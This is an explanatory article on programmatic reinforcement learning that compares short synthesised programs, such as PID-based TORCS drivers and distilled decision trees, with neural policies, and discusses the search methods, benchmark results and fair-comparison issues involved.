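# Why synthesised programs stay small and trail neural policies, and what this means for safety-critical control

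## Policies written as programs and policies held in neural networks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns to control something, such as a car, a robot or a game character, by trying actions and collecting a numerical reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule that maps observations to actions. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, a large array of numbers that works well but that nobody can read. A smaller line of research looks for policies written as short programs, which an engineer can read, edit and sometimes prove things about. The usual way to find them is program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that meets a goal. For years the synthesised programs were mostly a few lines long, and they usually collected less reward than networks on the same task.

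### States, actions and rewards

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard set-up as a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation of all or part of the environment's state, and the policy turns that observation into an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a crash or the finish of a race. The return is the total reward over the episode, and the aim of learning is a policy with the highest possible average return.

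Many algorithms weight later rewards slightly less, using a discount factor γ just below 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which favours reaching the goal sooner. Control engineers study the same loop, but they call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and they minimise costs instead of maximising rewards.

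Somebody has to choose the reward. In TORCS, an open-source car racing simulator with detailed physics, the natural goal is a short lap time, but a lap time arrives only once per lap. Verma (2021), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used a substitute that the simulator can compute at every step:

reward = V cos θ − V sin θ − V |trackPos|

V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and trackPos is the distance from the centre line, scaled so that the edges of the track lie at −1 and +1. A car pointing straight along the track at a speed of 100 receives a reward of 100 per step on the centre line and 50 per step halfway to the edge.

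### How a network learns a policy

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. A neural policy is a neural network that takes observations as input and outputs actions. *300 lines of python code to demonstrate DDPG with Keras* (yanpanlau, 2016), a blog tutorial, builds one for TORCS. Its input is 29 numbers: nineteen distances to the edge of the track in different directions, three components of speed, the spin of the four wheels, the car's angle, its position across the track and the engine speed. These feed into two layers of 300 and 600 units, followed by three outputs for steering, accelerator and brake.

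The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The tutorial's algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. For each recorded situation, the algorithm uses calculus to find how the critic's estimate would change if the action changed slightly, and how the action would change if each weight changed slightly. Multiplying the two gives the gradient, the direction in which a small adjustment of all the weights raises the estimated return fastest. The algorithm takes a small step in that direction and repeats. This is usually called gradient descent, because maximising return is the same as minimising its negative. During training, the algorithm also adds random noise to the actions so that the car tries things the current policy would not do.

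Gradient descent, the most successful training method in the field, needs the policy to be smooth, so that a tiny change to a weight produces a tiny change in the action. A program's constants can be tuned in a similar way, but its structure can't, because there is no small step from an `if` to a `+`, or from one sensor to another.

### What a programmatic policy can look like

A programmatic policy is a policy written as source code or a decision tree that a person can read. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) describe learning either a neural or a programmatic policy as a search for the policy with the highest expected return within some class of candidates. The class is every setting of one network's weights for a neural policy, and every program in some language for a programmatic policy.

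The simplest class is the linear law, in which each action depends on a weighted sum of the observations. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse et al., 2025) gives one for MountainCar, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to get over a hill. The policy uses the car's position and velocity to compute a score for each of three actions, then takes the action with the highest score. For a car near the bottom of the valley (position −0.5) moving right at 0.02, the scores are −0.53 for pushing left, −0.08 for coasting and 0.60 for pushing right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27. In both cases the car pushes in the direction it is already moving, which helps it build enough momentum to leave the valley.

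A decision tree is a series of nested if-then questions with an action at the end of each path. In an ordinary, or axis-aligned, tree, every question compares one observation with one threshold. In an oblique tree, a question may use a weighted sum of several observations, which makes it more powerful but harder to picture. Trees can be very small. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) reports a policy for Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing itself upwards, with a single question about one of six sensors.

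Unlike linear laws and trees, a state machine has memory. It is always in one of a few modes, each with its own action, and it switches modes when the observations meet certain conditions. Rajabpour and colleagues give the example of a car boxed in by two parked cars. In the first mode, it drives forward and steers left. When the gap in front shrinks to 0.30, it switches to a second mode and reverses to the right. Once it has cleared the car in front, a third mode straightens it out. The car can therefore act differently in the same position, depending on what it was doing a moment earlier.

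The remaining common form, and the one in the racing program below, is a set of if-then rules that choose between ready-made controllers.

### PID control, policy languages and sketches

The ready-made controller is usually a PID controller, a long-standing standard in industry. It holds some measured quantity at a target, as a cruise control holds a car at 100 km/h. Its input is the error, the target minus the current reading, and its output is a sum of three terms:

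output = c₁ × (current error) + c₂ × (sum of past errors) + c₃ × (change in the error)

The proportional term, P, adjusts the throttle more the further the car is from its target speed. On its own, it leaves the car slightly too slow on a long hill, because some error has to remain to keep the throttle open. The integral term, I, grows for as long as that shortfall lasts and so removes it. The derivative term, D, responds to how fast the error is changing, and reduces the throttle adjustment when the error is already shrinking fast. An engineer tunes a PID controller by setting three constants, one for each term.

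A synthesiser needs to know which programs it may consider. A policy language settles this with a grammar, a set of rules that spell out every legal program. The language of Verma and colleagues contains constants, variables, basic operations, an operation `peek` that fetches one reading from a sensor's history, and an operation `fold` that combines several readings, for instance by adding them up. It allows far more programs than any search could cover. The researchers therefore narrowed it with a sketch, an outline of the program with holes for the synthesiser to fill. In simplified notation, where a vertical bar means "or", the sketch for driving is:

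```
E ::= C  |  if B then E else E
C ::= c1*P + c2*I + c3*D
B ::= (weighted sum of latest readings) > 0  |  B and B  |  B or B
```

A program E is either one PID controller C, or a condition B that chooses between two smaller programs. The people who wrote the sketch chose PID control for the car and left open the number of controllers, the sensors, the conditions for switching and all the constants. Sketching is still used, but the work is divided differently. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent, meaning a language model that writes, runs and revises code, to propose the sketch, and an exhaustive search to fill in the parts left open.

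### A racing program, line by line

From their sketch, Verma and colleagues obtained a program for the accelerator on a track called Aalborg, with an algorithm that uses a trained network as its guide. Their version writes out the full PID formula in both branches. Since the branches differ only in the target, a shorter equivalent is:

```
1  if 0.001 - TrackPos > 0 and 0.001 + TrackPos > 0:
2      target = 0.44
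3  else:
4      target = 0.40
5  accelerator = 3.97 * (target - latest RPM)
6              + 0.01 * (sum of target - RPM over last five readings)
7              + 48.79 * (previous RPM - latest RPM)
```

Line 1 tests whether the car is within 0.001 of the centre line. Lines 2 and 4 set a target for the engine speed, RPM, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a slightly higher target if the car is centred. Lines 5 to 7 are the three PID terms. The researchers limited the sum in line 6 to five readings.

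Suppose the car is centred and the last five RPM readings are 0.40, 0.40, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.42. The target is 0.44, so the current error is 0.02 and line 5 gives 3.97 × 0.02, or about 0.079. The five errors are 0.04, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.02, which add up to 0.16, and line 6 contributes about 0.002. The engine speed has just risen by 0.01, so line 7 gives 48.79 × (−0.01), or about −0.488. The total is about −0.41. According to the TORCS competition manual, *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013), the accelerator runs from 0 (no gas) to 1 (full gas), and the simulator limits values to that range. The car therefore gets no gas for that step, even though the engine is still below its target speed.

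The derivative term dominates whenever the engine speed is changing, because a change of 0.01 between two readings has as much effect as an error of 0.12. When the speed is steady, the `if` matters more. At a constant engine speed of 0.41, the centred car gets about 0.12 of full gas and the off-centre car gets none.

The lower target probably applies for most of a lap. On the manual's scale a value of 1 is the edge of the track, so on a road ten metres wide the test in line 1 passes only when the car is within 5 millimetres of the centre line. Verma's thesis describes a close relative of this program, with a somewhat wider band, as a rule to accelerate when the car is aligned with the track's axis and slow down otherwise, which is a fair summary of the intention.

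A companion program, a single PID controller with no conditions, steers towards a TrackPos of 0 using the constants 0.97, 0.05 and 49.98. The whole driver contains ten distinct numbers and uses two of the 29 available sensors. The neural network it was compared with has three layers of 600 units each, plus some smaller ones. If those 600-unit layers are fully connected in sequence, the connections between them alone have 720,000 weights.

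### Three claims for programs

Verma and colleagues gave several reasons for accepting the restrictions of a program, and three of them run through the later literature.

One is readability. A person can trace the accelerator program by hand, as above, and change the target in line 4 knowing how the rest will be affected. The researchers conceded, however, that interpretability is hard to demonstrate by experiment, and they argued instead from the program's compactness. Kohler and colleagues point out that the field still has no agreed definition of interpretability. A reader can also understand every symbol in line 1 and still misjudge what it does on the road, as the 5-millimetre band illustrates.

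Short programs are also easier to verify. Verification tools can check a few lines of arithmetic for all possible inputs at once, and Verma and colleagues used them to prove limits on how far the accelerator can move. They judged their own neural network too large for the network verifiers of 2018.

The last is transfer to situations not seen in training. The programs completed laps on four unfamiliar tracks where the networks crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues dispute the explanation, arguing that the programs avoided crashing because they drove more slowly, and that a network trained with a more cautious reward can often do the same.

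### The price in performance

Because it drove more slowly, the program had worse lap times than the network on both training tracks. Researchers have also compared programs with networks in MuJoCo, Atari games and Karel. MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which jointed robots, such as the two-legged HalfCheetah, learn to run or swim by applying forces at their joints. Atari games are 1980s console games in which the policy works from either the pixels of the screen or a list of the objects on it. Karel is a grid world in which a robot moves, turns and handles markers, following programs as short as "if there is a marker in this square, pick it up and move on".

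The performance loss varies a good deal between tasks. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), a tree copied from a HalfCheetah network earned a return of 5,023, compared with the network's 8,898. On Swimmer, a simpler MuJoCo robot, the tree and the network both earned 355. Programs written by language models have recently done better. Those in *Code to Control* (2026) outscored PPO, a standard algorithm for training neural policies, on all six Atari games in the comparison. But PPO trained for only 100,000 steps, and neural policies often need millions.

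Synthesised programs stayed short for so long and scored lower than neural policies, but the two facts may not have the same cause. Search may have failed to find longer, better programs that the policy language allowed. Copying from a network may have lost some of what the network had learned, or the tasks may have needed only a few lines. Researchers also kept programs short on purpose. Verma and colleagues allowed up to five nested `if` statements, but when two programs had lap times within a second of each other, their algorithm kept the one with fewer. If search was the obstacle, a better search should find longer programs with higher returns in the same language. Such programs may exist but be of little use to an engineer who wants a readable one, if the limit was how much a person can read.

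## How far programs trail networks in the environments they were trained in

The gap between programs and networks ranges from nothing on some tasks to more than half of the network's return on others, and any explanation for it has to fit that range.

### Lap times in TORCS

Verma and colleagues made an early comparison of programs and networks in 2018 on two TORCS tracks, the fairly easy CG-Speedway-1 and the more demanding Aalborg. They trained a network on each track with DDPG, then used it to guide the search for a program. Each controller drove a three-lap race, and the researchers averaged the lap times and the reward per time step.

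| Track | Network, lap time | Program, lap time | Program slower by | Network, reward | Program, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 54.27 s | 61.56 s | 13% | 118.39 | 115.32 |
| Aalborg | 109.66 s | 158.87 s | 45% | 71.23 | 54.91 |

The gap is smaller in reward than in lap time. The program's reward was 3% lower than the network's on CG-Speedway-1 and 23% lower on Aalborg. The network probably lost more points for swerving and straying from the centre line, because its steering was more erratic. The standard deviation of its steering was 4.6 times the program's on CG-Speedway-1 and 3.6 times on Aalborg.

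The researchers also synthesised programs without `if` statements, which left a single PID controller for each action. These programs lapped CG-Speedway-1 in 61.60 seconds and Aalborg in 165.13 seconds. Switching between controllers therefore saved almost no time on CG-Speedway-1, the easy track, and about six seconds on Aalborg, the hard one, where the program that switched was still 49 seconds slower than the network.

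Verma and colleagues found smaller gaps on three classic control tasks. The network scored −63 on Acrobot, −85 on MountainCar and 198 on CartPole, in which the policy keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. The best programs scored −84, −108 and 183. On a scale from the lowest score the researchers listed for each task (0%) to the network's score (100%), these programs reached 85%, 80% and 92%.

Part of this shortfall came from the search. With a different method for tuning the constants, the CartPole program scored only 143. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) later found a program with a single `if` that earned the maximum of 500 on a longer version of the task. This shows that a short program can balance the pole, although the 2018 search did not find one that did so reliably.

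### Forty thousand small policies

Two race tracks and three exercises are little evidence for a general conclusion. Kohler and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small policies to copy expert networks on a much broader set of tasks, including classic control, MuJoCo robots and Atari games in which the policy receives a list of objects. The small policies were linear laws, ordinary decision trees, oblique trees and neural networks much smaller than the experts.

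To compare how hard the classes of policy are to understand, the researchers started from simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out a policy's action from an observation. Studies with human subjects are expensive, so they used two measurements of the code as stand-ins. They first "unfolded" every policy into plain Python that writes out each arithmetic operation. For example, HalfCheetah has 17 observed values and six motors, so a linear policy for it needs 102 multiplications. A numerical library can express these in one short command, but the unfolded program shows them all.

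The researchers then measured the size of the unfolded program in bytes and the time it took to compute an action. A program can be long to read but still quick to run. For example, a balanced decision tree with 64 leaves contains 63 tests, but reaching any one action takes only six of them.

The copies matched the experts on classic control but, on average, not on MuJoCo or the Atari games. Results varied widely between tasks, however. No small policy solved Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers while its oxygen runs down. Simpler policies did no worse on Pong or on LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land softly on a pad. No class of policy offered the best balance of size and return on every task.

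The small networks failed on Seaquest too, so the failure can't be due only to writing a policy as rules. Smallness itself may be the obstacle. But every small policy in the study was a copy, so the copying may have failed on a game that a small policy could in principle play well.

### Removing leaves from a tree

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* allowed larger copies. It converted ten trained networks into decision trees with up to 1,024 leaves, where a leaf is an action at the end of a path. Hardly anyone could keep a tree of that size in mind, even though its rules are explicit.

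| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | 94 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | 262 | 236 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees earned 56% of the network's return on HalfCheetah and 46% on Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. The study suggests that 1,024 leaves were too few for these robots, but it did not test larger trees. The Walker2d tree's return also varied more than the network's, with a standard deviation of 1,061 compared with 401.

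The researchers then made the trees smaller. Their most successful method counts how often the policy visits each part of the tree while it runs, removes a batch of the least-visited parts and runs the policy again. If the return falls too far, the method splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. This protects branches that the policy seldom uses but needs, such as one that prevents a rare crash.

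On most tasks, the return fell slowly as the tree shrank, then dropped sharply. The pattern was less regular on LunarLander with continuous actions, where the return fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 219 with 654 and 155 with 120, then rose to 206 with 32. The 32-leaf tree achieved 78% of the network's return with about 3% of the original tree's leaves. The standard deviations were between 91 and 146, so part of the dip and recovery may be chance. Even so, most of the 1,024 leaves added little to the return. On Acrobot, removing some leaves even raised the return for a while, possibly because the original tree had fitted noise in its training data.

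### Programs that learn without copying

Some of the losses above may come from copying a network rather than from the small size of the program. Hu and colleagues separated the two by training programs directly on the reward. Their method uses gradient descent to adjust a weighted blend of many programs, and gradually forces the blend towards a single program. That program is a chain of `if` statements up to six deep, each testing a weighted sum of the observations. They gave every method the same training budget and ran each three times. The table shows the average scores on eight of their nine tasks.

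| Task | PPO network | Tree copied from the network | Program trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −63 | −68 | −80 |
| MountainCar | −99 | −97 | −111 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| LunarLander | 283 | 164 | 260 |
| Pusher2D | −87 | −88 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | −780 | −1,107 | 724 |
| Ant CrossMaze | −657 | −997 | 220 |

On LunarLander, the copied tree lost 42% of the network's return and the program trained directly lost 8%. DoorKey, a grid world where the agent needs a key to get through a door, shows the same pattern. Copying therefore explains much of the gap on these two tasks, but not the results on Acrobot and MountainCar, where the copied tree did better than the program trained directly.

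In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary decision trees directly. The trees averaged about 50 nodes, counting both questions and leaves, and performed about as well as networks in most environments.

### Cases where programs scored higher

In the table above, the program beat the network by a wide margin on HalfCheetah Hurdle and Ant CrossMaze. But Hu and colleagues note that standard PPO is known to struggle with these tasks, and its score on HalfCheetah Hurdle varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 759. The program beat a network that had barely learned the task, and a stronger training algorithm might have produced a better network.

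A larger experiment comes from artificial life, the study of simulated organisms. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt a classic test from the early 1990s. Simulated creatures live on a 100-by-100 grid, where they eat plants, avoid carnivores and hide in trees. They learn during their lives and pass on their policies with mutations. A trial ends when the last creature dies or after 2,000 steps.

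The researchers ran 4,000 trials with neural policies and 4,000 with programmatic ones, using the same 28 inputs and the same starting conditions. Populations with programs survived for 1,277 steps on average and those with networks for 1,075. The difference of 202 steps has a 95% confidence interval of 180 to 223, so chance does not plausibly explain it. The difference would probably be larger without the 2,000-step limit, because 902 programmatic populations were still alive at that point, compared with 479 neural ones.

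But the network was very weak. It had a single layer, as in the original test, so it could do little more than compute one weighted sum of its inputs for each of its two outputs. Creatures that moved at random survived for 864 steps, and the network improved on that by only about 25%.

The program was also not much like the readable rules in earlier examples. Each of its two clauses had a condition that weighed all 28 inputs. The clauses were "soft", meaning that both could influence an action at once, in proportion to how well their conditions fitted. Together, the two conditions had 56 weights, as many as the network needs to connect 28 inputs to two outputs. The experiment shows that one small structure can learn better than another, but not how a program would compare with a modern network.

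### What makes a comparison fair

Rajabpour and colleagues examined earlier claims that programs handle unfamiliar situations better than networks do. The later conference version of their paper, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, attributes much of the reported difference to uncontrolled experimental factors. These factors can also distort comparisons in the training environment.

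The gap between programs and networks depends partly on what each policy can observe. On one Karel task, a network that saw the whole grid scored 0.32 in training and a program with a few local sensors scored 0.81, but a simpler network with those sensors and a record of its last action scored 1.00. The program can also have the advantage in what it observes. Rajabpour and colleagues designed SparseMaze, a maze with wide corridors, in which a network scored 0.09 and a program written by a language model scored a perfect 1.00. The program read the positions of all the walls and the goal from the simulator and calculated a route before moving. The network seems to have sensed only the squares around it, though it had a memory for combining what it observed as it moved.

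Prior knowledge matters for the same reason. *EliteTable* (Farmer, 2026) used a language model to write policies for six standard tasks. The model received documentation of each task, which for one walking robot included the meaning of every observation and the details of the reward. A network normally has to learn all this by trial and error. Farmer describes the experiment as a test of search with documented knowledge and does not claim a matched comparison with neural training.

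A fair comparison also requires programs and networks to have similar amounts of practice in the environment. This count should include the practice a copied program's teacher needed and, for a program found by search, the testing of every rejected candidate. Each of Farmer's searches could test up to 500 candidates on ten episodes each, or 5,000 episodes in all. On Acrobot, where an episode can last 500 steps, that allows up to 2.5 million steps, so a network trained for 100,000 steps would be a poor comparison.

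Whether a tree beats a network can depend on which network it is compared with. In the pruning study, the LunarLander tree beat its teacher network by 233 to 149, but the well-trained PPO network of Hu and colleagues scored 283 on the same task. Percentages of a teacher's return also depend on how good the teacher is. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) found that trees kept about 100% of the return on two Atari games, MsPacman and RoadRunner, and 81.8% of a PPO network's return on LunarLander. But one of the study's three MsPacman networks always took the same action, and a copy of such a policy needs no rules. The Atari trees also needed another neural network to condense the screen into 16 numbers, so the full policy was only partly readable.

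A fair comparison also requires both policies to pursue the same goal. Rajabpour and colleagues retrained the TORCS network with half the weight on forward speed. With this reward, the network lost its lead over the 2018 program on the easier track, taking 77 seconds per lap to the program's 61. On Aalborg, the network was faster, at 144 seconds to 158. These times cover only the networks that learned to finish a lap, 13 out of 30 on the easier track and 4 out of 15 on Aalborg.

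As that success rate shows, the best run can be much better than the average one. Rajabpour and colleagues also trained 30 state machines and 15 networks to leave a tight parking space, and tested each from 100 starting positions like those in training. The best state machines and the best networks solved all 100, but on average the networks solved 86% and the state machines 26%.

Another problem is that the best program found in a search may have scored well partly by luck. Farmer's searches ranked programs by their average score over ten fixed episodes and replaced the leader only when another program scored higher, so the best score could never fall. When Farmer tested the winners on 100 new episodes, the final winner did worse than the first-round winner in six of the ten Acrobot searches. The typical decline was small and could be due to chance, but it did not show in the search scores,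 which had risen.

### Which tasks show a gap

The number of continuous actions is one of the better predictors of how far a program trails its network. HalfCheetah and Walker2d have six motors each, while Swimmer has two. Each leaf of an ordinary tree holds one fixed setting for each motor, so the tree can only approximate smooth movements in steps. A tree with 1,024 leaves can cover every combination of 32 settings per motor when there are two motors, but only three settings per motor when there are six, since four would take 4,096 leaves. A good tree doesn't need every combination, but this difference may explain why the Swimmer tree lost nothing and the other two lost about half.

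Programs with formulas at their leaves, such as the PID controllers in TORCS, avoid this limit. In TORCS, the gap between program and network grew with the difficulty of the track. The program drove cautiously everywhere, which left it relatively close to the network on CG-Speedway-1 but far behind on Aalborg.

The form of the observations also matters. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that trees are best suited to categorical environments, where observations take a few distinct values, such as whether a door is open or closed. A single test in the tree separates such cases exactly. Marton and colleagues found that their small trees outperformed networks in such environments. This advantage depends on the training method, though, as the tree copied from a network on DoorKey shows.

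In Atari games, the source of the observations is not enough to predict whether a program will trail a network. Small policies receive the same kind of object list in Pong and Seaquest, but Pong mostly requires the paddle to follow the ball. In Seaquest, the right move depends on enemies, divers and oxygen at once, and a policy has to switch aims as the situation changes.

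## Searching for a program

A program can score below a network only because the search never reached a better program that the policy language allows. Searches find short programs much more easily than long ones, because the number of candidates grows very quickly with length and a candidate's score reveals little about which change would improve it.

### How quickly the candidates multiply

Suppose a policy has to be a decision tree for an agent with eight sensors and four actions. Each question compares one sensor with one of ten thresholds, so there are 80 possible questions. In a complete tree of depth d, every path has d questions before it reaches an action. Such a tree contains 2^d − 1 questions and 2^d leaves, and the number of trees is

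80^(2^d − 1) × 4^(2^d)

| Depth | Questions | Leaves | Possible trees | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1,280 | 1.3 seconds |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 36 hours |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 44 million years |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 1.5 × 10³⁸ | 5 × 10²⁷ years |

Scoring a tree takes at least one simulated episode, and more if the result depends on the starting position. The last column assumes one episode per tree and a thousand episodes per second. A computer a million times faster would still need 44 years for depth 3.

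Some of these trees are duplicates. At depth 1, 320 of the 1,280 trees have the same action on both leaves, so the question has no effect and these 320 trees give only four different policies. Synthesisers save time by skipping such candidates. Gumin and colleagues, for example, use "antipatterns" to rule out parts of the search space. But even removing 99.9% of the depth-3 trees would leave more than 10¹⁵.

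### Short programs first, constants second

A search that lists every candidate normally starts with the shortest programs, because there are few of them to check. If it started with the depth-3 trees above, it would never get to the others. When the goal is a high return, the search usually has no natural stopping point, so it runs until its time is up and outputs the best program found so far. In the example, a budget of a million candidates covers every tree of depth 1 and less than 1% of those of depth 2, so the search can only output a small program, of depth 2 at most.

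Ten thresholds per sensor is also a coarse choice. The TORCS driver from 2018 contains ten distinct numbers, and if each could take only ten values, a single program structure would have 10¹⁰ versions. Synthesisers therefore usually search for the structure and the constants separately. Verma and colleagues took the current program, replaced its numbers with unknowns, deleted some parts and regrew them according to the sketch, trying shorter replacements first. A second search then looked for good values for the unknowns. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) writes this division as two nested problems:

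max over structures [ max over constants ( expected return ) ]

The outer search judges each structure by the best constants that the inner search finds, so a weak inner search can make a good structure look bad. Verma and colleagues tried two inner searches on the three classic control tasks. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical estimate of which settings are promising and tests those. A constraint solver looked for constants that would reproduce a trained network's actions in as many recorded situations as possible. The solver gave the better program on all three tasks. Its programs scored −84 on Acrobot and −108 on MountainCar, compared with −127 and −144 for those found with Bayesian optimisation.

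The researchers explain that the solver suits tasks with only two or three possible actions, on which Bayesian optimisation got stuck more easily. The solver could not handle continuous actions, so they had to use Bayesian optimisation in TORCS. Constants remain a problem for programs written by language models. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) adds a numerical search because guessing their values while writing the code is inefficient.

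### What one changed token does

A token is a word or symbol in a program, such as `if`, `+` or the name of a sensor. Changing one token can ruin the return or have no effect on it. In the TORCS steering program, the first term is 0.97 × (0 − TrackPos), which steers the car towards the centre line. Replacing the minus with a plus makes this term steer the car away from the line. In the accelerator program, by contrast, the target of 0.44 applies only when the car is within a few millimetres of the centre line, so changing it would probably make little difference to the lap time.

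A program's structure has no gradient to follow, so the search has to change the program, run it and see how well it performs. Hu and colleagues point out that a simple search also gets little information from each run, because it keeps only the final score and discards the record of which actions led to which rewards.

### TORCS without a sketch or a teacher

The 2018 TORCS search had help from a sketch, which prescribed PID controllers, and a teacher, the trained network that the program was meant to imitate. Verma and colleagues removed each in turn and gave the search twelve hours.

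Without the sketch, the policy language was too large, and the search found no program that could finish a lap on either track.

With the sketch but no teacher, the search found a program that lapped CG-Speedway-1 in 127 seconds, compared with 62 for the program found with both. On Aalborg it found no program that could complete the race. The researchers used a teacher because matching its action in each situation is a simpler goal than maximising a reward that accumulates over a whole lap, although imitation also has drawbacks.

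Both experiments failed because the search did not find the 62-second program, which can be written in the policy language and fits the sketch.

### Hill climbing

Local search is an alternative to listing programs in order of size. It starts with one program and repeatedly makes small changes. A common version is hill climbing:

1. Write a random program by applying the rules of the grammar until no holes remain.
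2. Make a batch of variants, each time deleting a random part of the program and regrowing it at random.
3. Run every variant, and move to the best one if it scores higher than the current program.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no variant is better, then start again with a new random program.

The search stops at a local maximum, a program that scores at least as high as all the variants tested, even if a much better program exists elsewhere. It may also stop because the variants all behave the same way. In *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces*, Moraes and Lelis (2024) measured this duplication in MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game in which players gather resources, train units and fight. They generated 50 programs, made 1,000 variants of each and compared their actions on three maps. On average, 19% of the variants behaved exactly like the original.

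To avoid the duplicates, Moraes and Lelis built a library of program parts. They ran an ordinary search on one map, collected the parts of every program it tried and tested each part in 400 recorded game states. They kept a part only if its actions differed from those of every part already in the library. On new maps, 80% of the search's changes inserted library parts and the rest used randomly generated code. When the search used library parts alone, only 1% of the variants were duplicates.

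For the same number of games, the search with the library found stronger policies than the ordinary search on five of six maps. On the sixth, where a simple policy was already very strong, the methods tied. Testing fewer duplicates can't fully explain the advantage, because removing 19% of the tests would speed up a search by only about a quarter. The library also carried over useful code from the first map. This gave more than a head start, because the search with the library also did better overall than one that began with the finished program from that map.

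Moraes and Lelis then tested the resulting programs against the winners of the last three MicroRTS competitions, one of which was a neural policy. The programs won every game against the network on a large 64 by 64 map, but scored 41% on a small 9 by 8 map, counting a draw as half a win. The network had learned to control individual units precisely in combat, which the policy language could not express, so a better search in the same language would not remove that disadvantage.

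### LEAPS

Another approach is to rearrange the programs so that those with similar behaviour lie close together. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called LEAPS for Karel, the grid world with a robot and markers. Karel programs contain loops and conditions but hardly any numbers, so almost all the difficulty is in the structure.

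They had also tried training a network to write a program one token at a time. When it had to reproduce the behaviour of a program with a `while` loop and three conditionals, this network scored 0.16 out of 1.1, while LEAPS scored 0.57. It mostly wrote long lists of actions, probably because these earned reward sooner than loops and conditions did. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) had more success treating program writing as a reinforcement learning problem. Its transformer, the type of network used in language models, was competitive with a leading synthesiser in a grid world and needed fewer trials.

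LEAPS works in two stages. In the first, the researchers generated 50,000 random programs, which averaged 17.9 tokens and had at most 44. They trained an encoder network to turn a program into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a decoder network to turn the embedding back into the program. An embedding works like a position on a map.

Programs with different text can do the same thing, as `repeat 2: move` and `move; move` do, so training on the text alone would not put programs that behave alike in the same region. The researchers therefore added two goals. The decoded program had to act like the original, and a third network had to predict the original's actions from the embedding and the state of the grid.

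The second stage searches the map for a program that performs a given task, using the same map for every task. The algorithm picks a batch of random points, decodes them into programs and runs them. It then concentrates the next batch around the points whose programs scored best, and continues until the search converges or the budget runs out.

LEAPS matched or beat the neural policies on five of six Karel tasks. It scored a perfect 1.00 on StairClimber and Maze, 0.81 on TopOff, 0.45 on FourCorners and 0.18 on CleanHouse. On the sixth, Harvester, where the robot has to pick up a marker from every square, LEAPS scored 0.45 and a network that saw the whole grid scored 0.90. The researchers' handwritten solution to Harvester was longer and more complex than most of the 50,000 training programs, so it probably lay in a part of the learned program space that training had covered poorly. The comparison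 may overstate how well the programs did against neural policies, since Rajabpour and colleagues later got a much better result from a simpler network on one Karel task.

### Chaining programs together

*Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) identified two weaknesses in LEAPS. LEAPS could not produce programs much longer than those it was trained on, and it gave each program a single score, with no indication of which part was responsible for it.

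They began with a better training set of one million programs of up to 40 tokens. It excluded programs with actions that cancel each other out, such as a left turn followed by a right turn. With this set, LEAPS itself improved from 0.45 to 0.82 on Harvester and from 0.18 to 0.28 on CleanHouse.

HPRL adds a neural network that selects a point on the map, decodes it into a program and runs it. The network then receives the new state of the grid and the reward, and selects the next program. After five rounds, the chain of programs can be about 200 tokens long, and each program has received its own reward.

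HPRL earned a perfect score on all six tasks, but two of them, StairClimber and Maze, were easy, because 1,000 programs drawn at random from the map included at least one solution to each. The longer programs are also less readable than they seem. The network receives the grid as input before each choice, so it can assemble a different chain for each starting position, and a chain taken from one episode may not be the whole policy.

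Liu and colleagues also tested whether HPRL could reproduce long programs. The targets were plain lists of actions, and a score of 1 meant that the robot passed through the same states.

| Length of target | LEAPS | HPRL |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 75 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

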